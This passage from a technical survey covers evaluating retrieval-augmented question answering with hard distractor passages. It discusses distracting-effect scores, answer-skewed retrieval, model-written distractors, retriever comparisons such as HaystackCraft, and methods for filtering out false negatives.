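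Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, surrounded one relevant passage with four distractors, either all weak or all hard. Across six models, accuracy was 5.1 to 9.1 points lower with the hard distractors than with the weak ones. For Llama-3.3-70B, it fell from 90.3% to 83.5%. Amiraz and colleagues found a gap of about the same size with a single distractor. The two experiments graded answers differently, but the similar gaps suggest that adding three more hard passages may do little further harm.

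Standard search metrics don't capture this difference because they score every non-answering passage as zero. Trappolini and colleagues instead give each passage a score whose size is the probability that the model answers when it sees only that passage. The score is positive if the passage contains the answer and negative if it doesn't, so an irrelevant passage scores −DE. Their metric averages the positive and negative scores separately and gives the negative average a weight of one third, which worked well across their models and datasets. Its correlation with answer accuracy was up to 36% higher than that of the standard metrics.

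A single-passage score does not capture how passages interact. Cuconasu and colleagues placed one hard passage, with a DE above 0.8, among weak ones and computed the DE of the whole set for Qwen 2.5 7B. It was 36–44% when the hard passage came first or last and 28–34% when it was in the middle, so the weak passages apparently diluted the hard one's effect.

Passages that are harmless alone can also cause errors together. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context*, give an example from a reasoning task on long documents. The model answered correctly when given any one of several passages alone, but incorrectly when given all of them. DE would miss such cases, since it applies only to passages that don't answer the question. The pattern of errors also differed between Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o.

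### Making passages harder than those a search returns

A search may not supply a strong distractor for every question, because the retriever may miss it or the corpus may not contain one, for example when only one document covers the topic. Amiraz and colleagues therefore tried two other sources of distractors, a modified search and passages written by a language model.

The modified search, answer-skewed retrieval, looks for passages that are close to the question but far from its answer. Amiraz and colleagues encode the reference answer a as if it were a passage, with the passage encoder E_D, and replace the question's vector E_Q(q) with

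E_sub(q, a) = E_Q(q) − λ E_D(a)

The number λ sets how strongly the search avoids the answer. Because the retriever scores passages by dot product, a passage's new score is its similarity to the question minus λ times its similarity to the answer. A second version subtracts only the part of the question's vector that points in the same direction as the answer's vector:

E_proj(q, a) = E_Q(q) − λ [ (E_Q(q) · E_D(a)) / ‖E_D(a)‖² ] E_D(a)

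With λ = 1, the new vector is at right angles to the answer's vector, so similarity to the answer does not affect a passage's score. The subtraction version can penalise that similarity.

Amiraz and colleagues tuned λ on 700 validation questions. At λ = 0.5, the search returned almost the same passages as ordinary search. At λ = 2, it drifted off topic, and the average DE was only 0.08 with subtraction and 0.19 with projection. They chose subtraction with λ = 1 because it more often found the most distracting passage for a question.

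Even at that setting, the passages were on average less distracting than those from ordinary retrieval, probably because an answer's vector also encodes the topic. In the Millennium Falcon example, moving away from "Lando Calrissian" probably also moves the search away from other passages on Star Wars characters and their ships, which are the best distractors. The method also adds little because a filter already removes passages that answer the question from the ordinary results. It is mainly useful for adding variety. In the airbag example, it returned a passage on a 1987 Porsche that misled Qwen-2.5-7B even when the gold passage was in the prompt.

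For the written distractors, Amiraz and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the question, the correct answer and two examples, and had it write a title and three or four sentences. They used four kinds of passage. The examples below are from their prompts for the question "In which city would you find the Petronas Twin Towers?", whose answer is Kuala Lumpur.

| Kind | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
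| Related topic | True statements that mention a similar entity | An agency that sells tickets to the towers has its main offices in Rome |
| Hypothetical | A past or imagined situation with a different answer | Planners considered Petaling Jaya as a site |
| Negation | A wrong answer, marked as wrong | Petaling Jaya is not home to the towers |
| Modal statement | A wrong answer, marked as uncertain | The singer Selena Gomez, in a trivia quiz, guesses Petaling Jaya |

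Modal statements had the highest average DE of the four kinds, and related-topic passages had the lowest. A modal statement names a wrong answer of the right type in a sentence that reads like a reply to the question. A reader that overlooks the disclaimer will repeat the wrong answer. A related-topic passage may also mention a city, but it connects the city to something other than the towers.

One modal passage falsely linked the song "On the Road Again" to the film *Smokey and the Bandit II* but also stated that the link was a misconception. Falcon-3-3B answered with that film, although the prompt also contained the gold passage with the correct answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*.

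Ordinary retrieval with a reranker produced the most distracting passage for more questions than any other method, but another method did better for about 48% of questions. Choosing the highest-scoring passage from all eight methods (four kinds of search and four kinds of generated text) gave far more distracting sets than any one method. Amiraz and colleagues used such sets to fine-tune readers.

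Picking the passage with the highest DE tends to select passages that answer the question and should have been filtered out, since they make the model answer and so score close to 1. Using generated passages also changes what the test measures, because some contain invented claims. A reader's resistance to invented claims may matter in practice, but it is a different ability from ignoring true statements about the wrong event, so a test that includes both kinds of passage should report their results separately.

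### Which retriever finds the hardest passages?

If a strong retriever returns more misleading passages than a weak one, the choice of retriever changes how hard the test is. The evidence for such a difference between dense and sparse retrievers is consistent, but the difference is usually small.

In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu and colleagues found that ADORE's distractors lowered Llama 2's accuracy slightly more than Contriever's, whether they added one, two or four. With two distractors, Llama 2 answered 39.7% of questions correctly when they came from Contriever and 38.2% when they came from ADORE. With four, the figures were 38.0% and 36.3%. The gap was about 2 points in all three tests, much smaller than the drop of almost 14 points, from 56.4%, when they added one Contriever distractor to the gold passage.

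Contriever was a weaker retriever than BM25 in that study. BM25 ranked a passage containing the answer string first for 29.7% of test questions, compared with 25.0% for Contriever, and ranked one in the top ten for 66.6%, compared with 60.9%. Tests that use Contriever may therefore contain somewhat easier distractors than tests that use a better retriever.

Repantis and colleagues also found little difference between negatives chosen by a sparse retriever and by a dense one. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 31.0% of questions exactly right without negatives, 24.0% with 79 negatives chosen by BM25 (sparse), and 23.0% with 79 chosen by BGE-small (dense). Qwen2.5-1.5B is very small by current standards, and the passages came from SQuAD's small corpus rather than from all of Wikipedia.

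The most detailed comparison is in *Haystack Engineering* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025). Its benchmark, HaystackCraft, uses the English Wikipedia of 4 April 2025, which has 6,954,909 articles and 97,442,472 links between them. The tests described earlier retrieve 100-word passages, but HaystackCraft retrieves whole articles to keep each one's line of thought intact, as a search engine does when it returns full pages. A reader therefore has to find one sentence in a long article, so its errors may come from the article's length as well as from misleading content.

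The benchmark has 500 questions from Natural Questions and MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require facts from several articles. Of the 500 questions, 20% need one article, 58% need two, and the rest need three or four. Because both datasets used older copies of Wikipedia, Li and colleagues checked the questions by hand and removed outdated or ambiguous ones.

For each question, they put the needed articles into the context and filled the remaining space with the highest-ranked other articles, up to a set size between 8K and 128K tokens. They used three base retrievers:

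- BM25;
- Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a dense retriever;
- a hybrid, which combines the positions of each article in the other two rankings.

They also tested each of these with Personalized PageRank reranking, which simulates a person who starts at the five or ten top-ranked articles, follows links at random and keeps returning to the start. Articles move up the ranking if this person would visit them often.

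The evaluation covered twelve models, from Llama-3.1-8B to OpenAI's o4-mini. The score was F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. With only the needed articles in the context, the models averaged 67.7. The table shows their average with 128K tokens and the share of needed articles that each method placed in its top 40 results. "Ranked order" means the articles appeared in the retriever's order.

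| Method | Needed articles in top 40 | F1, ranked order | F1, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 47.4% | 52.6 | 47.9 |
| Dense | 53.5% | 50.1 | 44.8 |
| Hybrid | 60.3% | 49.6 | 46.3 |
| BM25 with PageRank | 60.0% | 55.7 | 50.9 |
| Dense with PageRank | 65.7% | 53.7 | 49.7 |
| Hybrid with PageRank | 69.1% | 55.1 | 50.9 |

The dense retriever produced harder contexts than BM25. At 128K tokens, all twelve models scored lower with it, by 2.5 points on average. This is consistent with the idea that better search brings in more misleading text. The hybrid retriever's results fit that idea less well, because it found more of the needed articles than the dense retriever, but its contexts were about as hard in ranked order and slightly easier in random order.

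PageRank found more of the needed articles than any other method, but the contexts it built were easier than those of the retriever it started from, which contradicts the idea that better retrieval makes contexts harder. Llama-3.1-70B gained the most, with its F1 rising from 25.1 to 36.2 with the hybrid retriever.

PageRank may help by moving the needed articles closer to the top, where some models use them better. But it also raised scores by about 3 to 5 points when the articles were in random order, so most of the gain must come from which articles fill the context. Li and colleagues suggest that PageRank pushes down misleading articles that have few links to the rest of the results. It may instead bring in articles that repeat the needed fact. The paper counts every article outside the annotated set as a distractor, even if it contains the answer and so makes the context easier. Deciding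 between these explanations would require checking the added articles for answers.

The order of the articles affected some models more than the choice of retriever did. With the dense retriever at 128K tokens, Gemma-3-27B scored 49.0 in ranked order and 34.7 in random order, while Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better in random order. Comparisons of how hard two retrievers' passages are should therefore use the same ordering for both. Li and colleagues also tested agents that search over several rounds, where the models' own mistakes distracted them further.

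### Longer contexts reach weaker distractors

DE falls with rank, so distractors weaken on average as the context grows, but the most distracting one remains in it. In their study of positional bias, Cuconasu and colleagues measured the average and highest DE for contexts of increasing size. The highest DE reached very high values, while the average rose and then fell. The average started low because the first few passages often answered the question, and those counted as zero.

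In HaystackCraft, the average F1 with BM25 fell from 67.7 without distractors to 66.6 at 8K tokens and 52.6 at 128K. With the dense retriever, it was 64.8 at 8K and 50.1 at 128K. Adding the highest-ranked articles thus lowered F1 by 1 to 3 points, and filling the larger context with lower-ranked articles lowered it by another 14 or 15. The larger drop may come from the combined effect of many weak distractors or mostly from the length alone, and this comparison can't separate the two.

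A better design keeps the prompt length fixed and changes only the hardness of the negatives. Repantis and colleagues did this with their 20-excerpt prompts. Phi-2, a small model, gave exactly the right answer to 52.5% of questions with the gold excerpt alone and to 24.5% when 19 top-ranked negatives were added. Replacing 15 of those negatives with excerpts from much further down the ranking raised accuracy to 30.5%, which recovered about a fifth of the 28-point loss. The remaining loss isn't all due to length, because four top-ranked negatives were still in the prompt.

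The size of this effect depends on excerpt length. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same replacement recovered 4.5 points with 50-word excerpts, a gain that could be due to chance, and none with 80-word excerpts. Repantis and colleagues suggest that longer excerpts keep more of the text that supports the answer, which makes the gold excerpt easier to recognise.

Luo and colleagues controlled length in another way, using reports, papers and manuals instead of Wikipedia. Each of their 270 questions had its own hard negatives, which were documents of 10 to 40 pages on a similar topic. For the random condition, they gave each question the hard negatives of other questions, so both conditions used the same pool of documents and had nearly the same length. Without any added documents, gpt-5-mini scored 76.3%. With two, it scored 73.7% when they were hard negatives and 76.7% when they were random. With four,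 it scored 70.7% and 74.8%, so the random documents did almost no harm.

The results for newer and larger models were less clear. With four added documents, gemini-3.5-flash did slightly better with hard negatives than with random documents (72.6% against 71.1%), while grok-4.3 did worse (68.2% against 70.7%). Differences of this size on 270 questions may well be due to chance. Luo and colleagues chose their hard negatives by topic, without measuring how much each one misled a reader, so some may have been weak.

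### When the tested system uses a different retriever

A test built with one retriever may also be harder or easier than what a system using another retriever faces. In HaystackCraft, the difference between BM25 and dense retrieval averaged 2.5 points, and PageRank raised scores by 3.1 to 5.5 points in ranked order. Differences of this size matter if a team wants to predict how often its own system will answer correctly, but less if it only wants to choose a reader. When the twelve models were ranked by F1 at 128K tokens, switching from the dense retriever to BM25 changed the order of only Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-14B, which were 0.04 points apart with the dense retriever.

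The average can still hide large differences between questions. Amiraz and colleagues found that the method that produced the most distracting passage often varied from question to question, so a test with distractors from a single retriever will miss some of the errors that another retriever's results would cause. A team that wants to know how its system fails should mine distractors with that system's retriever and reranker, and split the corpus into units of the length the system uses.

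## How are passages that do answer the question filtered out?

A retriever also ranks passages that answer the question near the top, so a tester has to remove them before using the rest as hard negatives. In the Natural Questions test set that Cuconasu and colleagues used, Contriever's top ten passages contained an accepted answer for 61% of questions. Without filtering, about six in ten prompts would therefore contain an accepted answer even though the tester expected the reader to abstain.

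Amiraz and colleagues also checked for answers that were worded differently. Using a different retriever, they found at least one passage that gave the answer for 1,926 of 2,000 questions from Natural Questions.

A filter can leave false negatives in the test, or it can remove a passage that doesn't answer the question (over-removal). The example below shows both errors with four invented candidate passages. The question is again "who owned the millennium falcon before han solo", the only accepted answer is "Lando Calrissian", and the gold passage comes from the article "Millennium Falcon".

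| Passage | Article | Text | Answers the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | Han Solo | Solo won the Millennium Falcon from Lando at cards. | Yes |
| Cloud City | Lando Calrissian | Lando Calrissian runs Cloud City, where Solo lands the Millennium Falcon. | No |
| Freighter | Millennium Falcon | The Millennium Falcon is a modified freighter that Han Solo flies. | No |
| Junkyard | Unkar Plutt | Unkar Plutt owned the Millennium Falcon years after Han Solo lost it. | No |

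A perfect filter would drop the card-game passage and keep the other three.

### Matching the answer string

The simplest filter drops every passage that contains an accepted answer. It usually converts the passage and the answer to lower case first and removes punctuation and articles such as "the". With 150 search results for each of 2,655 questions, a laptop can check all of the roughly 400,000 passages in minutes.

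String matching suits questions with short, distinctive answers. The version of Natural Questions used in these tests includes only questions whose answers have at most five tokens. Even with such short answers, string matching misses other wordings, such as "Lando" in the card-game passage.

String matching misses some passages that imply the answer without stating it. *RocketQA* gives an example for the question "How many kilohertz in a megahertz". The second-ranked passage defines kilo as times 1000 and mega as times 1,000,000, and converts 0.005 megahertz into 5 kilohertz. Anyone can work out the answer from that, but a search for "1,000 kilohertz" would not find the passage. *RocketQA* also notes that string matching doesn't work for questions that call for an explanation, since they have no short answer to look for.

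String matching also removes passages that don't answer the question. It drops the Cloud City passage, which contains the full name without stating who owned the ship. Normalisation can make this worse, because "U.S." becomes "us" once the script removes the full stops, and then matches the pronoun.

### Dropping the whole gold article

A tester can instead drop every passage from the article that contains the gold passage, which requires only the article's title. This reliably removes the dump's copy of the gold passage and neighbouring passages that repeat the answer.

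The rule does not filter passages from other articles. In the example, it keeps the card-game passage, from the article "Han Solo", and drops the harmless freighter passage. It also discards some of the best distractors, because the passages closest to the question are often in the gold article. The *One Piece* passage that misled all seven models tested by Amiraz and colleagues comes from the same article as the gold passage, "One Piece". Their two airbag distractors also share an article with the gold passage, "Airbag". Dropping the gold article would have removed all three distractors.

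The rule works better when the test retrieves whole articles, as in HaystackCraft, because the gold article is then a single item in the ranking.

### Testing for entailment

Entailment models, also called natural language inference models, judge whether one text follows from another. Amiraz and colleagues give such a model the passage as the premise and "the answer to {question} is {answer}" as the hypothesis. They drop the passage if it entails the hypothesis or contains the reference answer. For the Falcon question, the hypothesis is "the answer to who owned the millennium falcon before han solo is Lando Calrissian". The model can probably match "Lando" in the card-game passage to Lando Calrissian, so it should judge that the passage entails the hypothesis.

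Either check can remove a passage, so adding the entailment model can only remove more passages. It catches the card-game passage that string matching missed, but it can't restore the Cloud City passage. Using the entailment verdict alone would keep the Cloud City passage, but it would also admit any answering passage that the model failed to recognise, even one that contained the answer word for word.

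An entailment model is likely to miss a passage that answers the question when the passage is cautious or relies on context. For "Who started roses are red violets are blue?", the accepted answer is Sir Edmund Spenser, but the gold passage says only that the poem's origins "may be traced" at least as far back as lines he wrote in 1590. A strict entailment model could reasonably decide that this doesn't establish who started the poem. Pronouns cause the same problem if the sentence that names the person is in a different passage.

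Filtering takes one pass through the model per passage, which is practical for a few thousand questions. Both checks depend on the accepted answer, so mistakes in that answer, including outdated facts, can make both checks wrong.

### Score thresholds and skipped ranks

Researchers who train retrievers often have a labelled ("gold") passage for each question but no short answer, so they filter candidates by the retriever's score. *NV-Retriever* (Moreira, Osmulski and colleagues, 2024) compares several such rules. In the formulas, s(p) is the candidate's score and s(g) is the gold passage's score.

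| Rule | Keep a passage only if | Best setting in one comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the top ranks | its rank is greater than N | N = 10 |
| Absolute threshold | s(p) < t | t = 0.6 |
| Margin below the gold passage | s(p) < s(g) − m | m = 0.15 |
| Percentage of the gold passage | s(p) < c × s(g) | c = 0.90 |

The settings come from *Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2025), which tuned each rule for training a retriever. *NV-Embed* (2024) and *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), a set of models that search images of document pages, both use the percentage rule with c = 0.95.

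Suppose the gold passage for the Falcon question scores 0.80, and the candidates score 0.79 (card game), 0.77 (junkyard), 0.74 (freighter) and 0.70 (Cloud City). With c = 0.95, the cutoff is 0.76, so the rule drops the card-game and junkyard passages. With c = 0.90, the cutoff is 0.72, so it also drops the freighter passage. The margin rule has a cutoff of 0.65 and drops all four. All three settings are plausible, but they leave two, one and no passages, respectively.

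The rules take almost no extra compute, since the search has already computed the scores, but they assume that a high score means a passage answers the question. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, object that the percentage rule ignores variation between questions. A more basic objection for a stress test is that hard negatives are supposed to score high without answering the question, and a threshold removes the highest-scoring ones first.

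Thresholds can worsen results even in training. *Rethinking Negative Pairs in Code Search* (2023) found that removing more of the most similar negatives gave worse results, because some batches had no false negatives. A threshold set relative to the positive example's score also lowered results slightly.

### Rescoring with a cross-encoder

A cross-encoder, a type of model used for reranking, can also filter passages. *RocketQA* first trained one on labelled question-passage pairs, with negatives drawn at random from the retriever's top 1,000 results for MS MARCO and top 100 for Natural Questions. The cross-encoder then rescored the retrieved passages, and only those scoring below 0.1 became hard negatives for the retriever. Passages scoring above 0.9 became positives in a later training step, and the method did not use those in between.

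When the researchers checked the selected passages by hand, more than 90% had the right label. This figure doesn't show how many valid hard negatives were lost because they scored between 0.1 and 0.9. The junkyard passage might well be one of them, since it is about who owned the ship and when.

The paper's samples suggest that the negatives left after filtering are easier. One question is about the name of the test for a ruptured Achilles tendon. The example before filtering is the top-ranked passage, which answers the question by naming the Thompson test. The example after filtering is the ninth-ranked passage, which describes ultrasound measurements of the tendon in children.

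Cross-encoders don't need an accepted answer, but they are trained on labelled data that also contains false negatives. Thakur and colleagues suspect that this limits current rerankers. They had six rerankers rank each question's hard negatives, and counted how many of the passages that GPT-4o had flagged as answering the question were ranked at the top. The best reranker on each dataset ranked 88% of these passages at the top on SciDocsRR (scientific papers), 78% on FEVER (fact-checking claims), 64% on HotpotQA and 53% on FiQA (financial questions). GPT-4o's labels contain errors too, so these figures measure agreement between models.

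In 2021, *Condenser* estimated that this kind of filtering takes thousands of times as much computation as mining the negatives. That estimate is for training sets with hundreds of thousands of questions, whereas a test has a few thousand and needs filtering only once.

### Language models as judges

Thakur and colleagues replace the cross-encoder with two large language models. They give each model the question, the labelled positive passages and up to 25 hard negatives, and tell it to reason step by step about which negatives are actually relevant. The cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, checks every question, and GPT-4o then checks only the questions where GPT-4o-mini flagged a negative.

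The second check, by GPT-4o, removes many false alarms. GPT-4o confirmed at least one flagged passage for 83% of the questions it received from MS MARCO, 60% from Natural Questions and 42% from HotpotQA. It doesn't check questions for which GPT-4o-mini flagged no passages, so any passages that answer those questions stay in.

The paper lists May 2025 prices of $0.60 per million input tokens for GPT-4o-mini and $5 for GPT-4o. A test with 2,655 questions, 150 passages per question and about 140 tokens per passage has about 56 million input tokens. That would have cost about $33 with GPT-4o-mini or $279 with GPT-4o, plus the cost of the written reasoning.

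Three human assessors labelled 670 pairs of questions and hard negatives without seeing the models' verdicts. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.32 between the assessors and GPT-4o-mini and 0.39 between the assessors and GPT-4o. If the assessors and the model each flagged half of the passages, a κ of 0.39 would mean they agreed on about 70% of them, compared with 50% by chance. The pairs came from questions with at least one flagged passage, so they were probably harder to judge than average.

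In one case, GPT-4o wrongly removed a passage that would have made a good hard negative. For the question "Which is a food magazine, Latin Mass Magazine or Saveur?", it marked a passage about another food magazine, *Food & Wine*, as relevant.

*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses open models and divides the work differently. A Qwen3 model first copies out the part of each passage that answers the question or supports an answer, or returns NO_ANSWER if there is none. It then ranks the copied snippets by how well they answer the question. A negative becomes a positive if its snippet ranks above the labelled positive's, and is dropped from the training data if its snippet ranks lower. Only passages marked NO_ANSWER remain as hard negatives.

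This is a sensible way to clean training data, but it removes the passages most useful for a stress test. The junkyard passage would probably yield the snippet "Unkar Plutt owned the Millennium Falcon". The ranking prompt requires the model to put any answer that differs from the positive passage's answer below it, so the snippet would rank low and the passage would be removed. The *One Piece* passage with the date in 2007 would probably be removed for the same reason. A tester who uses this method should therefore drop only passages whose snippet matches the accepted answer.

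Of the ten hard negatives per question, the 8-billion-parameter version of the model relabelled or removed 7.0 on average, compared with 3.8 for the 32-billion-parameter version. The larger model agreed better with human judgements on 500 pairs, with a κ of 0.37 against 0.31. Choi and colleagues attribute part of the difference to errors by the smaller model, such as copying an "answer" from a passage that has none.

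### Gains in training and gains in testing

Researchers usually support filtering with results from training retrievers. On MS MARCO, *RocketQA* reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.333 without mined hard negatives, 0.260 with unfiltered ones and 0.364 with filtered ones. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) illustrates the effect of filtering by comparing ANCE, at 0.330, with the complete RocketQA system, at 0.370. But the complete system also uses a larger pool of negatives and extra training data, so RocketQA's step-by-step results are better evidence of the effect of filtering.

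Later gains are smaller. Thakur et al. and Choi et al. trained the same small retriever, E5-base, on the same seven datasets and tested it on 16 search benchmarks. They measured performance with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results.

| Treatment of suspected false negatives | Average nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.508 |
| Drop passages above 95% of the positive's score | 0.511 |
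| Drop passages that GPT-4o flagged | 0.511 |
| Relabel passages that GPT-4o flagged as positives | 0.515 |
| Relabel or drop, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters | 0.521 |
| Relabel or drop, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters | 0.501 |

Dropping flagged passages, which is all a tester needs to do, raised the retriever's score by only 0.003. With a larger retriever, Qwen2.5-7B, dropping them lowered the score from 0.504 to 0.502, while relabelling them as positives raised it to 0.518. Most of the benefit therefore came from the extra positive examples. These results don't measure how removing answering passages from a reader's prompt changes its score, so a filter that barely helps a retriever could still matter a great deal in a test.

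### Human judgement

People can apply all of these criteria at once and can also notice when the question itself is faulty. But for HaystackCraft, Li and colleagues checked only the questions by hand, not the thousands of articles that served as distractors.

A test with 2,655 questions and 19 distractors each has 50,445 question-passage pairs. At 30 seconds per pair, one person would need about 420 hours to read them all, and a second opinion would double that. Reviewers can save most of the time by reading only the passages that made a model answer when it should have abstained, since a passage that does contain the answer can cause this. But they will then miss false negatives that the model failed to recognise.

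People also disagree about whether a passage answers a question, so Choi and colleagues had two assessors label every pair independently and discuss any they labeled differently. Vague questions remain a problem even then. Thakur and colleagues discarded any training question with more than seven flagged passages, such as "what color is amber urine?", as probably too ambiguous.

### Verdicts on the four passages

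The table applies each filter to the constructed example. The results for the string and article rules follow directly from the rules. The threshold results assume the scores above and that the four passages rank in the top four. The table gives the likely result for the models.

| Filter | Needs the accepted answer? | Card game (should go) | Cloud City (should stay) | Freighter (should stay) | Junkyard (should stay) |
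|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String match | Yes | Kept, wrong | Dropped, wrong | Kept | Kept |
| Drop the gold article | No | Kept, wrong | Kept | Dropped, wrong | Kept |
| Entailment alone | Yes | Dropped | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| String match or entailment | Yes | Dropped | Dropped, wrong | Kept | Kept |
| Below 95% of the gold score | No | Dropped | Kept | Kept | Dropped, wrong |
| Skip the top ten | No | Dropped | Dropped, wrong | Dropped, wrong | Dropped, wrong |
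| Cross-encoder score below 0.1 | No | Dropped | Kept | Kept | Dropped, wrong |
| GPT-4o, shown the gold passage | No | Dropped | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Snippets, then ranking | No | Dropped | Kept | Kept | Dropped, wrong |
| Human reader | No, but it helps | Dropped | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Most filters that work without an accepted answer need a labelled gold passage or its article title instead, though skipping ranks and using an absolute threshold need neither. A tester nearly always has the accepted answer, because scoring the reader requires it.

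### How over-removal biases a test

When a filter drops a passage, the next one in the ranking replaces it, and lower-ranked passages are on average less distracting. If a test needs 19 distractors and the filter drops a share r of the results, the last distractor comes from about rank 19 / (1 − r). Dropping 60% of the results moves the last distractor from rank 19 to rank 47 or 48, so the test is easier than described and the reader looks more robust than it is.

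The bias is not the same for every question. String matching rarely drops a valid hard negative when the answer is "Lando Calrissian", but it often does when the answer is a common word or a large country:

- "two": if this word makes up 0.15% of ordinary text, about 14% of 100-word passages contain it by chance. A script that ignores word boundaries will also find it inside "network".
- "1998": few random passages contain this year, but many passages about the same event or person do, and those are the ones at the top of the ranking.
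- "United States": for a question on American history, most of the top results may contain the name.

If 90% of 150 search results contain the answer string, only 15 are left after filtering, too few for a 20-passage prompt. The tester then has to search deeper or drop the question. Dropping such questions shifts the test towards questions with rare names as answers. Filtering can also skew comparisons between question types, since a model may seem better at counting questions only because their distractors are weaker.

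When a question offers a choice, string matching can also leave distractors that mention only the wrong option. For the question about the two magazines, it removes every passage that mentions *Saveur* but keeps those about *Latin Mass Magazine*. String matching is useless for HotpotQA questions whose answer is "yes" or "no", because "no" occurs in many passages for unrelated reasons.

Passages that contain the answer by accident can still reward lucky guesses. A reader that misunderstands the Cloud City passage may reply "Lando Calrissian" because he is the most prominent other person in it, and the scorer would count that as correct when the gold passage is present. Dropping such passages avoids this problem but makes the distractors somewhat easier. One compromise is to drop every passage that contains the answer string when the answer is a distinctive name, but to drop only those that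 also entail the answer when it is a number, a year or a common word.

### Questions that need several passages

Filters that check one passage at a time don't work well for multi-hop questions, where the answer depends on facts from several passages. Another constructed question is "Which actor first played the man who owned the Millennium Falcon before Han Solo?" The answer is Billy Dee Williams. One gold passage links the ship to Lando Calrissian, and the other links Calrissian to Williams.

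The card-game passage supplies the first step but doesn't contain "Billy Dee Williams" or entail that he is the answer, so both checks keep it as a distractor. When both gold passages are present, it only repeats one of the facts, but if the tester has removed the first gold passage to make the question unanswerable, the card-game passage makes the question answerable again.

Two distractors can also answer a question together when neither does so alone. With 18 distractors, there are 153 pairs and 816 groups of three. Language models could check them all for a small test, but the number of checks would grow quickly with longer contexts.

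Automatic judges also have trouble with partial answers, as an example from HotpotQA shows. One question asks in what year "the premier professional ice hockey league in the world" began. Among the negatives, Thakur and colleagues found a passage that gives the founding year of the National Hockey League, 1917. The passage may not establish that this is the premier league, so whether it counts as a false negative depends on how much the tester expects the reader to know already. A passage labelled positive for the same question is about the Minnesota Wild, a team that joined the league later, and its date, 1997, is the wrong answer.

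MuSiQue, the multi-hop dataset that HaystackCraft draws on, avoids part of this problem by building each question from single-step questions with known answers. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs. To find the distractors among them, MuSiQue joins the single-step questions into one search query and removes all mentions of the intermediate answers. It searches only paragraphs that were gold passages for other single-step questions, so that a model cannot recognise the distractors by their style.

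To make the unanswerable version of a question, they picked one of its steps and made sure that no paragraph contained the answer to that step. In the constructed example, this would mean filtering on "Lando Calrissian" as well as "Billy Dee Williams". The card-game passage would still get through, because it uses only the first name. An entailment check on each step, with the single-step question and its answer in the hypothesis, would probably catch it. But each extra step adds another answer to filter on, so the filter also discards more valid hard negatives.

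## How many false negatives remain, and what do they do to the score?

Every filter misses some passages that answer the question. These false negatives stay in the prompt as "distractors", and each one can raise or lower the reader's score for reasons unrelated to distraction. Several teams have measured how common they are, and their figures range from 2% to 70%, largely because they counted different things. None of them measured the rate among Wikipedia hard negatives that have already passed an answer filter, which is the rate that matters most for these tests.

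### Where they come from

Annotators usually stop after marking one passage per question. MS MARCO has about 1.1 marked passages per question in a collection of 8.8 million passages, according to *RocketQA*. Choi and colleagues give an example from Natural Questions, "when was the united states pledge of allegiance adopted". The marked passage says Congress formally adopted the pledge in 1942, and one of the hard negatives says Congress officially recognised it on 22 June 1942.

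Sometimes the unmarked passage repeats the gold text under a different document number. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) give an example from multi-turn question answering in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*. The question is why glucose meters detect glucose and not other sugars. The retriever returned a document that contains the same explanation, word for word, as the gold document, but it is labeled a negative.

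Missing aliases are another cause. If the list of accepted answers has "3" but not "three", a string filter keeps a passage that says "three". To avoid this, *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), a test that fills long prompts with BM25 results from Wikipedia, uses gpt-4o-mini to check each hard distractor and remove any that gives the answer in other words.

Some questions have several right answers. Thakur and colleagues cite the MS MARCO query "name meaning yin and yang", for which the marked passage and the supposed negatives all give correct definitions. The *One Piece* question comes close. If it didn't ask when the series *first* aired on the channel, the 2007 date in the passage that misled all seven models would arguably be a valid answer, making the passage a false negative.

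The corpus may also come from a different date than the answers. In the Robert Griffin III example, the dump has him with the Baltimore Ravens, but the annotated answer is "currently a free agent" because the team released him between the two dates, as Liu and colleagues explain. Each answer was right at some point and the question doesn't specify a date, so a passage about his time with the Ravens answers it too.

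A filter that compares passages only with the annotated answer can in principle catch unmarked copies and reworded answers, but it can't catch a different valid answer or one from another date.

### Measured rates

The most quoted figure comes from *RocketQA*, which examined the unmarked passages that its retriever ranked highest for 100 MS MARCO questions and judged about 70% of them to be "positives or highly relevant". The paper's introduction shortens this to 70% positives, and Wischounig and colleagues repeat it in that form, but a highly relevant passage need not answer the question. The figure also describes unfiltered web passages.

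Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DuReaderretrieval*, found a similar problem in a Chinese benchmark built from Baidu searches. A program first labelled a passage positive if part of it closely matched a human-written answer. For the development and test questions, the team then ran BM25 and four neural retrievers, combined the top 50 results from each, and used a reranker to pick five passages per question for annotators to check. The annotators found at least one false negative for 71.53% of the questions, and the average number of positives per question rose from 2.43 to 4.91.

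Thakur and colleagues provide the largest counts for Wikipedia of questions with at least one false negative that GPT-4o confirmed. Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FEVER draw on Wikipedia, and MS MARCO draws on the web.

| Training set | Questions | Negatives per question | Questions with a false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58,568 | 98.5 | 19,199 (32.8%) |
| HotpotQA | 84,516 | 20.0 | 4,756 (5.6%) |
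| FEVER | 29,096 | 20.0 | 3,577 (12.3%) |
| MS MARCO | 485,823 | 25.0 | 326,301 (67.2%) |

The paper's text gives 56% for MS MARCO, but the counts in its table come to 67%.

Natural Questions looks much worse than HotpotQA, but it has five times as many negatives per question. If every negative were equally likely to be false, HotpotQA's 5.6% would correspond to about 0.3% of passages. For Natural Questions, the rate would be 0.4% if the models checked all 98.5 negatives per question, or 1.6% if they checked only 25, the most that fit in one prompt. The same calculation gives about 4.4% for MS MARCO. These rates depend on GPT-4o's judgements, which agreed only moderately with those of human assessors.

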